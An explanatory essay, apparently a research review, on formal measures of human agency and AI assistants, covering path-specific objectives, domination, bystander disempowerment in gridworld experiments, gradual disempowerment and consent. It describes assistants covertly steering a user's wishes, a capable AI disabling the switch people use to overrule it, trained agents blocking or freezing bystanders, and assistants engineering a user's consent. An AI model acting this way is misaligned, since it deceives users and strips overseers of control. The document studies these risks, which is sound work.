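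Identifying harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which again means choosing a baseline. It also requires judging which changes are bad. If the definition left harm out and treated all intentional influence as manipulation, a system that chooses maths exercises for a pupil would count as manipulating the pupil, because its purpose is to change what the pupil believes.

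Researchers can still measure part of this without settling the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective. It cites evidence that AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs in everyday advice conversations, and measures the same kind of shift to test an interface that discloses manipulative tactics. Disclosure would help the woman notice the assistant's remarks, but it wouldn't remove the assistant's reason for making them.

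### Cutting a causal path

A designer could try to remove that reason. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for an AI's actions, for features of the world and for the AI's utility, joined by arrows that show what affects what. The breakfast example has two routes from the assistant's action to its utility:

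action → transport → utility

action → wish → utility

Transport here covers the roads and the lift. The lower route may give the assistant an incentive to change her wish, because her wish can affect how much utility the assistant gets. Deleting the arrow from action to wish removes this route.

Deleting an arrow from a diagram doesn't stop remarks from influencing people. What changes is the calculation that the AI uses to choose. The path-specific objective scores an action a by

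U(a, Z_ā),

where Z is the part of the world that the AI should not use as a means, and Z_ā is the value it would have taken under a default action ā. The action has its usual effects on everything else. Suppose the woman wakes up wanting B, and the default is to say nothing.

| Assistant's action | Her wish afterwards | Ordinary utility | Path-specific utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the roads, say nothing | B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
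| Drive her to A, say nothing | B | 0 | 0 |
| Praise A, drive her to A | A | 1 | 0 |
| Praise A, repair the roads | A | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An assistant with the ordinary objective praises A and drives her there. Under the path-specific objective this scores zero, because the calculation assumes that she still wants B. The assistant gets the best score, 0.8, by repairing the roads, whether or not it also praises A. PERSUADE therefore ties with REPAIR, so the path-specific objective removes the assistant's motive to change her wish without giving it a motive to leave the wish alone.

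Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for what they call delicate parts of the world, where it is hard to specify the outcome we want and deliberate influence easily does harm. Removing an AI's incentive to influence these parts makes it safe only if undirected influence does little damage, a property they call stability. They tested the method in a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

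An AI trained this way may also exploit changes that it caused by accident. In a smaller example, an AI is rewarded for getting an ice cream. The reward is 1 if it takes a long path and 10 if it takes a short one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into a river. An AI with a path-specific objective takes the long path, but if a random slip has already put the person in the water, it takes the short one. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. Similarly, if an assistant had accidentally talked the woman out of B, it could drive her to A and still score well.

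Researchers generally can't estimate these effects over several steps by experiment alone, so perfect knowledge of causes would solve some of the method's practical difficulties. But it wouldn't determine which parts of a person count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If her wishes count as delicate but her beliefs don't, the assistant can still gain by misleading her about B.

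### The feeling of control

Under PERSUADE, nothing feels wrong to the woman, because she forms a wish, acts on it and usually gets where she meant to go. According to one theory that *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* reviews, we feel we caused an event when it matches a thought we had just before it.

In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this theory by asking students to move a pointer around a screen of small objects with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. On some trials the partner forced the pointer to stop at a particular object, and the student heard the object's name through headphones. Students rated the stop as more intended if they heard the name one or five seconds beforehand than if they heard it 30 seconds beforehand or just afterwards, although they had no more influence in one case than in the other. Their average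 ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, so the experiment made them uncertain about who was in control more than it created a firm illusion.

In a simpler experiment, people get a button and a light. When the light comes on often regardless of what they do, many report some control over it. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported that students with symptoms of depression were much less prone to this illusion than other students. A preregistered study in 2022, with 246 online workers and 134 students, found no such link. Many other experiments have found that frequent success inflates people's estimates of their control, so this effect is better supported than the idea that some people are immune to it.

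The feeling can also disappear while control remains. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of a person who can't speak as that person types. In a 1993 test with 12 autistic people and nine helpers, researchers sometimes showed the two partners different pictures. When the pictures differed, no pair typed the name of the disabled person's picture, and they often typed the name of the helper's. The helpers had been choosing the words while believing that they weren't. Later controlled tests have repeatedly found the same thing, which makes this the most dependable of these results.

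Researchers have tried to measure the sense of agency without relying on what people say they feel. In 2002 Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had participants press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later. People perceived the press as 15 milliseconds later, and the tone as 46 milliseconds earlier, than when either occurred alone. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger twitch instead, they perceived the twitch as 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone as 31 milliseconds later. Many later studies used the compressed interval between press and tone as a measure of the sense of agency. But in 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found equally strong compression in virtual reality when participants performed no intentional action. The compression may reflect a belief that one event caused the other, regardless of who acted.

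These experiments concern small actions over a few seconds, and none shows that a person could misjudge her control over her life for years. The facilitated-communication test does suggest that changing what a person does or knows, and seeing whether the outcome changes too, is a better check of her control than whether she feels in control. Maximum empowerment would pass this check for a car with a disconnected steering wheel, because turning the wheel makes no difference and the score is zero. It would still not detect the loss of agency in PERSUADE, because the woman's choice of road has its full effect.

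### Domination

Suppose the assistant repairs the roads, never tries to influence the woman's wishes, and could lock her front door at any moment but never does. Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination implies that she is still unfree. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Nobody stops the slave from doing what he likes, but he can do it only as long as the master is willing, so he has good reason to keep the master happy.

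In a 2011 article, Pettit based an argument for this view on Isaiah Berlin's comparison of freedom to open doors. If a person were free whenever the door he wanted to use was open, a prisoner could free himself by coming to want to stay in his cell. Berlin found this absurd and concluded that the other doors must be open too. Pettit added a doorkeeper who controls the doors. If the doors only had to be open given the doorkeeper's present mood, a person could free herself by flattering him. Pettit thought this equally absurd, so he concluded that the doors must stay open whatever the doorkeeper wants.

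Berlin's part of the argument explains what is wrong with an assistant that protects only access to option A. Pettit's addition applies to any measure that assumes the assistant's goodwill.

Christian List and Laura Valentini, in *Freedom as Independence* (2016), make this idea more exact by requiring that constraints be absent in a range of possible situations as well as the actual one. We can adapt this to attainability. Let D be the set of aims that the assistant might have, and C(g, d) the woman's chance of reaching goal g if its aim is d. Her robust attainability is then

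min C(g, d), over all d in D.

The result depends heavily on what D contains.

| Treatment of the assistant's possible aims | Attainability of each town |
|---|---|
| Its actual, benevolent aim only | 0.8 |
| Average, with a 1% chance that it turns hostile | 0.792 |
| The worst aim it could have | 0 |
| The worst aim, once it has given up every means of stopping her | 0.8 |

Critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend something close to the average. They hold that a power nobody is likely to use takes away very little freedom. Under the average, the assistant has almost no reason to surrender the lock, since that would raise her score by only 0.008, whereas under the worst case it has a strong reason. The 2025 version of goal-attainment power, with its pessimistic model of the person, is closer to the worst case.

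Using the worst case also raises a problem. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson argues that a large enough group of ordinary people could always combine to overpower someone. If every possible combination counted, nobody would ever be free. D therefore has to leave out some possibilities, and leaving out a conspiracy of neighbours while including a change in the assistant's behaviour needs a justification. One difference is that thousands of neighbours would have to coordinate, whereas the assistant could act alone.

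If D includes the possibility that the assistant's aims change, then any AI capable of overriding people dominates them, however kind it is. Learning more about people wouldn't help, because the problem is the AI's power over them, not a misunderstanding of what they want. One reply is that an AI whose aims can't change may limit people as a wall does, but doesn't dominate them. But if its developers can change those aims, they have the power that the AI seemed to have.

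Pettit offers a more promising reply. He doesn't count interference as domination when the person subject to it controls it. For example, someone might give a friend the key to their drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. A friend who refuses to return it sooner is carrying out the owner's will. By this standard, an AI that people can overrule or switch off need not dominate them. But a much more capable AI may be able to disable the switch. People would then be back in the slave's position, because their control over the AI would last only as long as it allowed.

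### Would she act differently?

A storm can close every road without dominating anyone, because domination requires an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a plug, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

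Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. It goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right, and 30% if it chooses left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left most of the time, and the mouse learns of this, it will start choosing left. They represent such changes by giving each variable in a causal diagram a second node for the rule that governs it. An arrow from the rule for the cheese to the rule for the mouse's choices shows that the mouse adapts. Under certain assumptions, their algorithm can use experiments of this kind to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

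This definition can detect false control. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who uses a sprinkler to keep his lawn green. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he might in one that includes his freedom to walk around the garden. Similarly, a woman with a disconnected steering wheel has no agency in a model that contains only the wheel and the car, even if she feels in control.

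Under PERSUADE, the woman passes the test because she would take the other road if someone swapped the roads to A and B and told her. By the definition, she is an agent whose goal is to be in A, regardless of where that goal came from.

Testing how the assistant adapts can show whether it is steering the user's wishes and not merely affecting them. Suppose praise for A made the user want to go to B. If the assistant would then praise B instead, it is steering. Kenton and colleagues use this reasoning to question an earlier proposal for recommender systems, which would reward a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The diagram for that proposal shows no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward. But if developers trained the model on past users' clicks, it may already reflect how recommendations change people, and the system would adapt to that.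 So a designer who removes a path from a diagram also has to check that the scoring rule doesn't restore it. The test still can't separate manipulation from teaching, because a good teacher also adapts to how her pupils respond.

The test can't detect domination if the assistant never interferes. The woman's actions have their full effects, she adapts to changes in those effects, and the assistant doesn't try to steer her. To detect her dependence, an experimenter would have to vary the assistant's aims instead of the effects of anyone's actions, and see whether she could still reach the towns.

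## Whose agency counts when an AI affects several people?

So far, the assistant has affected only the woman with roads to four towns. If she has a neighbour, the assistant may be able to widen her choices by narrowing his, and a measure that covers only her would not show his loss. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether AI assistants learn to widen one person's choices by narrowing another's. It builds on empowerment, the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states, and finds that an assistant trained to increase one person's influence often reduced someone else's.

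### An assistant and a bystander

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, relied on four example grids, including one where the assistant blocked a hallway with a box. Four examples can't show how common the effect is. For a later version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues randomly generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities the assistant might have.

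Each layout is a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. A simulated user and bystander each head for a goal, and neither's reward depends on the other's. The assistant can move boxes and learns through trial and reward to serve only the user. One training objective, empowerment maximisation, rewards it for the user's effective empowerment over the next three moves. The other, goal inference, rewards it for acting on the user's goal. According to the paper's appendix, the assistant can observe that goal, so goal inference is closer than empowerment maximisation to the learning-free setting.

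Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(random) − J(trained),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. D is positive if the bystander would have had more influence alongside an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
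|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the two objectives differ clearly only in the last two rows. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Under empowerment maximisation, the share fell from 56% to 31% when it could move boxes from a distance. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to pick one that hurts the bystander.

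When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the share rose from 58% to 96% under goal inference but fell from 31% to 27% under empowerment maximisation. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the difference comes from how each assistant treats the bystander's movements. For an assistant pursuing the user's goal, the movements are random interference, which freezing the bystander removes. An assistant maximising empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's future influence, so it gains less by stopping the movements. The rise is much better established than the fall, because a difference of 4 points between two sets of 100 layouts could easily be chance.

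Yang and colleagues also looked at individual runs from the worst layouts. Some assistants that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere, but left it in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counts as disempowerment because the comparison is with an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost no influence. The percentages therefore include both cases where the assistant took influence away and cases where it failed to provide it.

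The paper also proves a lower bound, D ≥ ηδ − ε. Here η measures how much more often the trained assistant takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander than a random assistant does. The bystander loses at least δ from each such action, and ε is the most the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. If η is 5, δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.6, the bystander loses at least 0.4. The bound is better suited to accounting for harm afterwards than to predicting it, because designers would usually have to watch the trained assistant to learn η and ε.

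An obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment and tested it in 110 generated layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Overall, it increased the bystander's reward and reduced the user's. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally but say their experiment does not establish which weights are right. The assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

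The percentages are not estimates for the homes and hospitals where Yang and colleagues expect such assistants to work. Their program looked for starting squares where boxes could hem the user in, which gave the assistant a reason to move the boxes. The grid is also so small that one box can block the only passage. The simulated people follow fixed planning rules, whereas a real bystander would complain if the assistant kept getting in the way. Still, the experiments show that an assistant can harm a bystander without malice, even when the user and the bystander are not competing for the same reward.

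### Adding up agency

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut and his co-authors had already proposed counting everyone. They extended their loss-weighted sum, K′, from one person to all the people an action affects:

Kʷ = Σ w(g, j) × f_new(g, j),

summed over every goal g of every person j. The terms mean the same as in K′, though the loss weight ζ can differ between goals and between people.

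Suppose the woman and her neighbour have separate roads to the four towns. Each can stay at home or try to reach any town, with a 0.5 probability of getting there. The assistant can LEAVE the roads alone or DIVERT the stones from his roads to hers. If it diverts them, she is certain to reach any town she chooses, and he cannot leave home. The table compares four ways of adding up their agency, counting home as a fifth goal.

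| Method | LEAVE | DIVERT |
|---|---|---|
| Kʷ, with attainability as the value of a goal | 6 | 6 |
| Average of the two people's totals, with double weight on the lower | 3 | 2.33 |
| Sum of empowerment in bits | 2 | 2.32 |
| Heitzig and Potham's P in bits, with ξ = 1 | 0 | −0.26 |

Kʷ gives a tie for every value of ζ because, like K′, it has no penalty for goals that a person loses completely. Subtracting a penalty for what he loses, as the repaired formula K″ does, would break the tie. With a penalty of 1 per unit lost, DIVERT scores 4. But if the same stones could serve three people as well as they serve the woman, those people's gains would again outweigh his loss.

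The second row is an example of a Generalised Gini index, which gives more weight to people who have less. The preprint suggested applying such an index to people's totals, and Mitelut and his co-authors compared this with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off. The third row gives the sum of bits, as used in Yang and colleagues' joint objective. This sum favours DIVERT, so an assistant can count both people equally and still leave one of them with no options.

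Heitzig and Potham built a stronger aversion to inequality into their measure. They combine each person's goal-attainment power, I, as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

summed over people, where ξ > 0 sets how strongly P resists inequality.

Most of the axioms behind this formula mirror those for I, with people in place of goals. They make P a function of a sum of terms f(I), one for each person, and require that delaying everyone's goals equally leave the ranking unchanged. Because I is a logarithm, an equal delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's I, and only linear and exponential functions preserve the ranking under such a shift. Heitzig and Potham rule out a linear f, which would give the plain sum of bits, by requiring that P rise whenever power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. That leaves f(I) = −2^(−ξI), up to a constant factor.

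With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 0.5, and a person with 2 bits adds 0.25. Two people with 1 bit each therefore give a sum of 1, and P = −log₂ 1 = 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, his term becomes 1. The other person's term shrinks as she gains bits but never reaches zero, so the sum stays above 1 and P stays below 0. Raising her to 2.32 bits, as DIVERT does, gives P = −0.26, and raising her to 10 bits gives P = −0.001. Her gain could offset a smaller loss. If he fell only to 0.5 bits, P would return to 0 once she reached 1.77 bits.

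Heitzig and Potham say ξ governs how strongly P protects a person's last bit of choice, but when two people have the same number of bits, the formula protects every bit. Suppose two people can each choose among 2,048 goals (11 bits). If one person's options fall to 1,024 goals (10 bits), no gain to the other can make up for the loss. However, a gain of 0.002 bits for a third person who has only 1 bit would outweigh it.

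The protection also depends on how many people gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people who start with 1 bit can't outweigh one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee holds against only one other person. If two others rise from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each, their gains outweigh the first person's loss. To protect one person against eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and P would depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights.

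Comparisons between people also depend on the list of goals. If the neighbour had the 16-colour lamp from the earlier example, its 4 extra bits would divide his term in the sum by 16. P would then give little weight to protecting him, even if he can't leave the house. Under Kʷ, by contrast, a longer list of goals gives a person more weight.

The number of people also affects both measures. Each additional person adds a positive term to the sum inside P, so P falls with every birth, no matter how much power the new person has. Kʷ rises with every birth if the new person's goals have positive value. An AI that could influence population size would therefore have a reason to shrink the population under P and to enlarge it under Kʷ, unless designers fixed the list of people in advance. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise.

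### Rights and unanimous preferences

Minimal rights can themselves conflict with what everybody wants. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen considered rules that pick the best outcome for a group from its members' preferences. He asked for three things:

- The rule works for any combination of preferences.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
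- At least two people each have a pair of outcomes, such as reading or not reading a certain book, that the rule ranks as that person does.

Sen proved that no rule can satisfy all three conditions and always find a best outcome. His example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
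| The prude's ranking | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man's ranking | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so "nobody" ranks above "the prude". The lewd man has the same right over his own reading, so "the lewd man" ranks above "nobody". Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so "the prude" ranks above "the lewd man". The three rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome the rule picks, another ranks above it. Sen's general proof constructs a similar circle for cases where the pairs of outcomes that the two people decide between have no outcome in common.

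Learning more about the two men wouldn't help an AI, because the table already contains all their preferences. A utility function ranks outcomes consistently, so no utility function over these three outcomes can respect both men's rights and their unanimous preference.

P and Kʷ with attainability as the value of a goal both avoid the circle by ignoring what people prefer, so either can go against a unanimous wish. If the neighbour were fond of the woman and wanted her to have his stones, she and the neighbour would both prefer DIVERT, but P would still rank LEAVE higher.

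The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Sen in 1974 that rights settle certain matters in advance and so limit collective choice, rather than ranking outcomes. Economists including Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura later developed a related approach using game forms, which specify what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions. In this approach, each man may accept or refuse the book. If both follow their own tastes, the lewd man reads it. This violates nobody's rights and requires no ranking of outcomes.

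This removes the contradiction, but both men would still rather the prude had read the book. They could agree that the prude will read it and the lewd man won't, and an AI could suggest such a bargain without imposing it. Sen objected that someone would have to check that each man kept his promise, which is the kind of intrusion that rights should prevent.

People's permitted actions would limit what an AI may do, rather than being added together in a sum. A rule against taking the neighbour's stones without his consent excludes DIVERT, however many people the stones might help. A rule against freezing bystanders would have prevented the freezing in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Such rules are less useful when two people's permitted actions conflict, as when both need a corridor that only one can use at a time. They also wouldn't require the assistant to free the bystander trapped in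 the corner, unless the designers added a duty to help.

### When every AI serves its user

People can also lose agency through the combined effect of many AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and states even if no AI tried to seize power. It also argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

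They argue that these large systems serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would eventually fail if people's basic needs went unmet. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose their wages and the power to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them, so a loss of influence in one area would speed up losses in the others.

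Each AI could always serve its own user. Suppose 100 villagers each have an assistant, and each assistant can take an action that raises its own villager's chance of reaching the towns by 0.05 and lowers everyone else's by 0.001. The action is worthwhile for each assistant serving its own villager, but if all of them take it, each villager gains 0.05 and loses 99 × 0.001 = 0.099, so a chance of 0.5 falls to 0.451.

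An assistant that gave everyone equal weight would refuse, because the total loss exceeds the gain. But if only one assistant refuses, its villager's chance falls to 0.401. A good way of adding up agency therefore solves the problem only if most systems use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to face similar pressure, with those that keep people in charge losing out to those that don't.

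They distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Measures of individual agency could easily miss relative disempowerment. Suppose a woman votes in a referendum with a million other people, each equally likely to vote either way. Her chance of getting the result she votes for is about 0.5004. If an AI-run government ignored the votes and tossed a coin, her chance would be 0.5. Her own agency would hardly change, but the voters together would have lost the ability to decide. Heitzig and Potham mention also measuring the power of groups to attain collective goals, which would capture this loss.

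Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat technology as driving society and underestimate how people would respond. He points out that feedback in these scenarios only makes the risks worse, whereas he expects people to organise for and against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and some trends to reverse. Borrowing a metaphor from Alex Roland's book *War and Technology*, he argues that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He doesn't conclude that the transition will be safe, and thinks the most serious disruption might come from social conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI.

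Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and resist. They reply that the interests pushing for AI in the economy would also put pressure on politics and culture, making resistance harder to coordinate. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Strikes and boycotts work while companies need workers and customers, so resistance is more likely to succeed before AI has replaced them. Past technologies are a limited guide, because societies still depended on human labour after adopting them. The resistance Jedlička expects comes from people and institutions, so his objection doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues' claim that aligning each AI system with its user or designer would not be enough.

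It is also unclear what evidence would show that humanity is losing influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, points out that people who have AI write all their code may not be disempowered in any important sense. It suggests supplementing figures on AI use with evidence such as user interviews.

*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude.ai, a consumer chat assistant, for signs that the assistant might distort individual users' picture of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. These results provide little evidence about the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen without an AI misleading anyone.

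## Should an AI protect agency that people willingly hand over?

Having a child limits where a couple can travel, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that no one wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. If a couple could choose freely among 16 holiday destinations before the birth and four afterwards, their empowerment would fall from 4 bits to 2. An assistant that counts only those bits would score higher by hindering them from having the child.

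If the baseline is what would happen if the assistant did nothing, it no longer has a reason to stop the couple from having a child without its help. But if they ask it to book an appointment at a fertility clinic, its help would narrow their later options, so an assistant that may never cause such a loss has to refuse.

A child also makes new goals possible, such as teaching her to swim, so a longer list of goals might show a gain in agency. But whether the assistant helps the couple should depend partly on their own decision, not on how many such goals its designers thought of.

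### Choosing to have less

If agency is the capacity to choose goals and achieve them, then choosing a goal that rules out other goals is a use of agency. Someone who never gave up an option would accomplish very little. If someone wants to give up an option, stopping her for her own good is paternalism, which the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined in 1972 as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's good.

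Dworkin later argued that extra options can also be a burden. Choosing takes time and effort, and others can hold someone responsible for a choice she would rather not have had. A person might reasonably hand such choices to an assistant. Empowerment and the sum of attainabilities do not account for these burdens, and goal-attainment power accounts only for the harm from mistakes.

One way to respect such decisions is to exempt any loss the person consented to. Suppose the woman with roads to four towns asks her assistant to DRIVE her to A, knowing that she will then be unable to reach the other towns today. Under the repaired formula K″, which subtracts a penalty for losses from the sum of attainabilities, DRIVE scores −0.5 with a penalty weight of 1. Waiving the penalty raises its score to 1, which is still below LEAVE's score of 2 because the three towns she can no longer reach add nothing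 to the sum. If we also count those towns at their old value of 0.5 each, DRIVE scores 2.5, more than LEAVE.

It still scores lower than REPAIR, which scores 3.2. Even with the exemption, an assistant that maximises agency will therefore ignore her request whenever it finds something more empowering to do. The exemption works better as part of a limit, under which the assistant does what she asks but may not cause any loss she hasn't agreed to.

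### Selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should leave adults free in matters that concern only themselves, but he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. We respect the man's choices for the sake of his liberty, and selling himself would end all later use of that liberty. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free". He saw that the argument could also apply to lesser commitments, but noted that ordinary life continually requires people to accept some limits on their freedom.

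Dworkin drew from this passage the narrow principle that paternalism is justified only if it preserves a wider range of freedom for the same person. Even this principle could justify a lot of interference. An assistant that followed it might refuse to help plan a dangerous expedition, because a climbing accident can also end all of someone's later choices.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to treating freedom as a quantity to preserve. On his view, a person who is sovereign over her own life may give up that sovereignty. He thought a state could still refuse to enforce slave contracts, because it is so hard to establish that anyone entered one voluntarily. Robert Nozick had already gone further in 1974, accepting that a free society would let people sell themselves.

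Mill's argument suggests that a formal definition of agency should protect the power to reverse a choice. Suppose the woman tells her assistant to drive her to A every morning unless she cancels the evening before. Today her chance of reaching B is zero, just as if she had signed away the choice for life. Over a week, she could cancel on the first evening and try the road to B on the other six days. With a 0.5 chance each day, her probability of getting there at least once would be 0.98, compared with 0.99 if she had never delegated the choice. After a permanent surrender it would still be zero, so a measure with a long enough horizon can distinguish delegation from slavery.

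But some valuable commitments are irreversible. Mill himself pointed out that someone who has encouraged others to rely on him takes on obligations that he can't simply cancel. Parenthood is the clearest case. An assistant that insisted on keeping the couple free to stop being parents would have to refuse to book their appointment at the clinic.

Designers could instead set a minimum level of agency and have the assistant refuse to help anyone go below it. With a minimum of 1 bit, it could help the couple, who keep 2 bits, but not the man who wants to become a slave. This rule is hardest on people with few options, who may have good reasons to trade one of them for something they need more. It would also stop the assistant from helping a dying patient refuse further treatment, though many people regard that choice as an important form of control over one's own life.

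### Binding oneself

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is about people who limit their own later choices. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster counted this as binding oneself because it relies on something outside Ulysses' mind, which a private resolution to stay on board would not. An AI assistant that refuses a user's later orders could bind the user in the same way.

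Dworkin's account of autonomy explains why willingly handing over agency need not be a loss. He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. When Ulysses hears the Sirens' song, he wants to go to them, but he also has a settled preference not to act on that desire, and the ropes tying him to the mast serve that preference.

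Goal-attainment power can represent part of this benefit because it allows for a person's mistakes. Suppose the woman's roads never fail, but town C has a casino, and whenever she sets out for another town, she turns off to C with probability 0.4. She asks the assistant to close the road to C.

| | Attainability of A, B and D | of C | Goal-attainment power in bits, ζ = 2 | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
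| Road to C open | 0.6 | 1 | 1.06 | 2 |
| Road to C closed | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Closing the road raises her goal-attainment power but lowers her empowerment, a measure that ignores temptation. Her goal-attainment power would rise by the same amount if the assistant closed the road without being asked. Goal-attainment power can therefore show that a restriction helps her pursue her goals, but not whether she chose it or someone else imposed it.

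Self-binding also conflicts with protecting the power to reverse a choice, because ropes that Ulysses could untie at any moment would not hold him. One compromise is to delay the reversal. Many gambling self-exclusion schemes, for example, let people ban themselves for a fixed period and don't let them cancel early. But the longer the period, the more the earlier self is making rules for someone who may have changed. Elster had similar doubts about his account of constitutions as self-binding, and acknowledged in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that the people who write a constitution are often binding others.

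The next table applies each rule strictly and measures the floor over the following year.

| Request | Exempt consented losses | Protect the power to reverse | Set a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with having a child | Help | Refuse | Help |
| Daily lifts that she can cancel | Help | Help | Help |
| Being tied to a mast for one night | Help | Refuse | Help |
| Becoming a slave for life | Help | Refuse | Refuse |

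The floor gives the answers most people would probably want in these four cases. But it provides no protection above that level, so an assistant could take away most of a person's options without asking. Designers would still need a consent rule for losses above the floor.

### Consent that an AI can shape

Suppose the assistant may drive the woman to A only if she agrees, and must otherwise repair the roads. Its score is her chance of getting today's wish, which is 0.8 if she refuses and 1 if she agrees. If the assistant knows a wording that will make her agree, the consent rule gives it a reason to influence her answer by using that wording.

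An assistant could get a user to hand over control without deceiving her. If she has a 10% chance of agreeing each time, independently of her earlier answers, asking on ten evenings gives a 65% chance of at least one yes. The assistant could also wait until she is tired, or do so much for her that she no longer feels able to manage alone. She would be sincerely answering an honest question, but the assistant would have chosen the conditions that led her to agree.

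An assistant with perfect knowledge would already know whether she would agree, so it might treat her predicted agreement as consent without asking. The exemption would then cover everything she wants, and the assistant would go back to serving her intent with no separate protection for her agency. To avoid this, the rule has to require her to actually say yes, even if everyone knows that she will.

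Dworkin thought that autonomy requires a person's reflection on her own desires to be free of manipulation. Feinberg's standard for voluntariness rose with the size of the risk and the difficulty of undoing the harm. An assistant could follow both by accepting a casual yes when a user hands over a minor, reversible choice, but requiring a settled decision, made without its influence, when she gives up control permanently. To apply this test, the assistant would have to estimate what she would have decided without its influence. If she would never have considered giving up control without the assistant, there may be no such decision to estimate.

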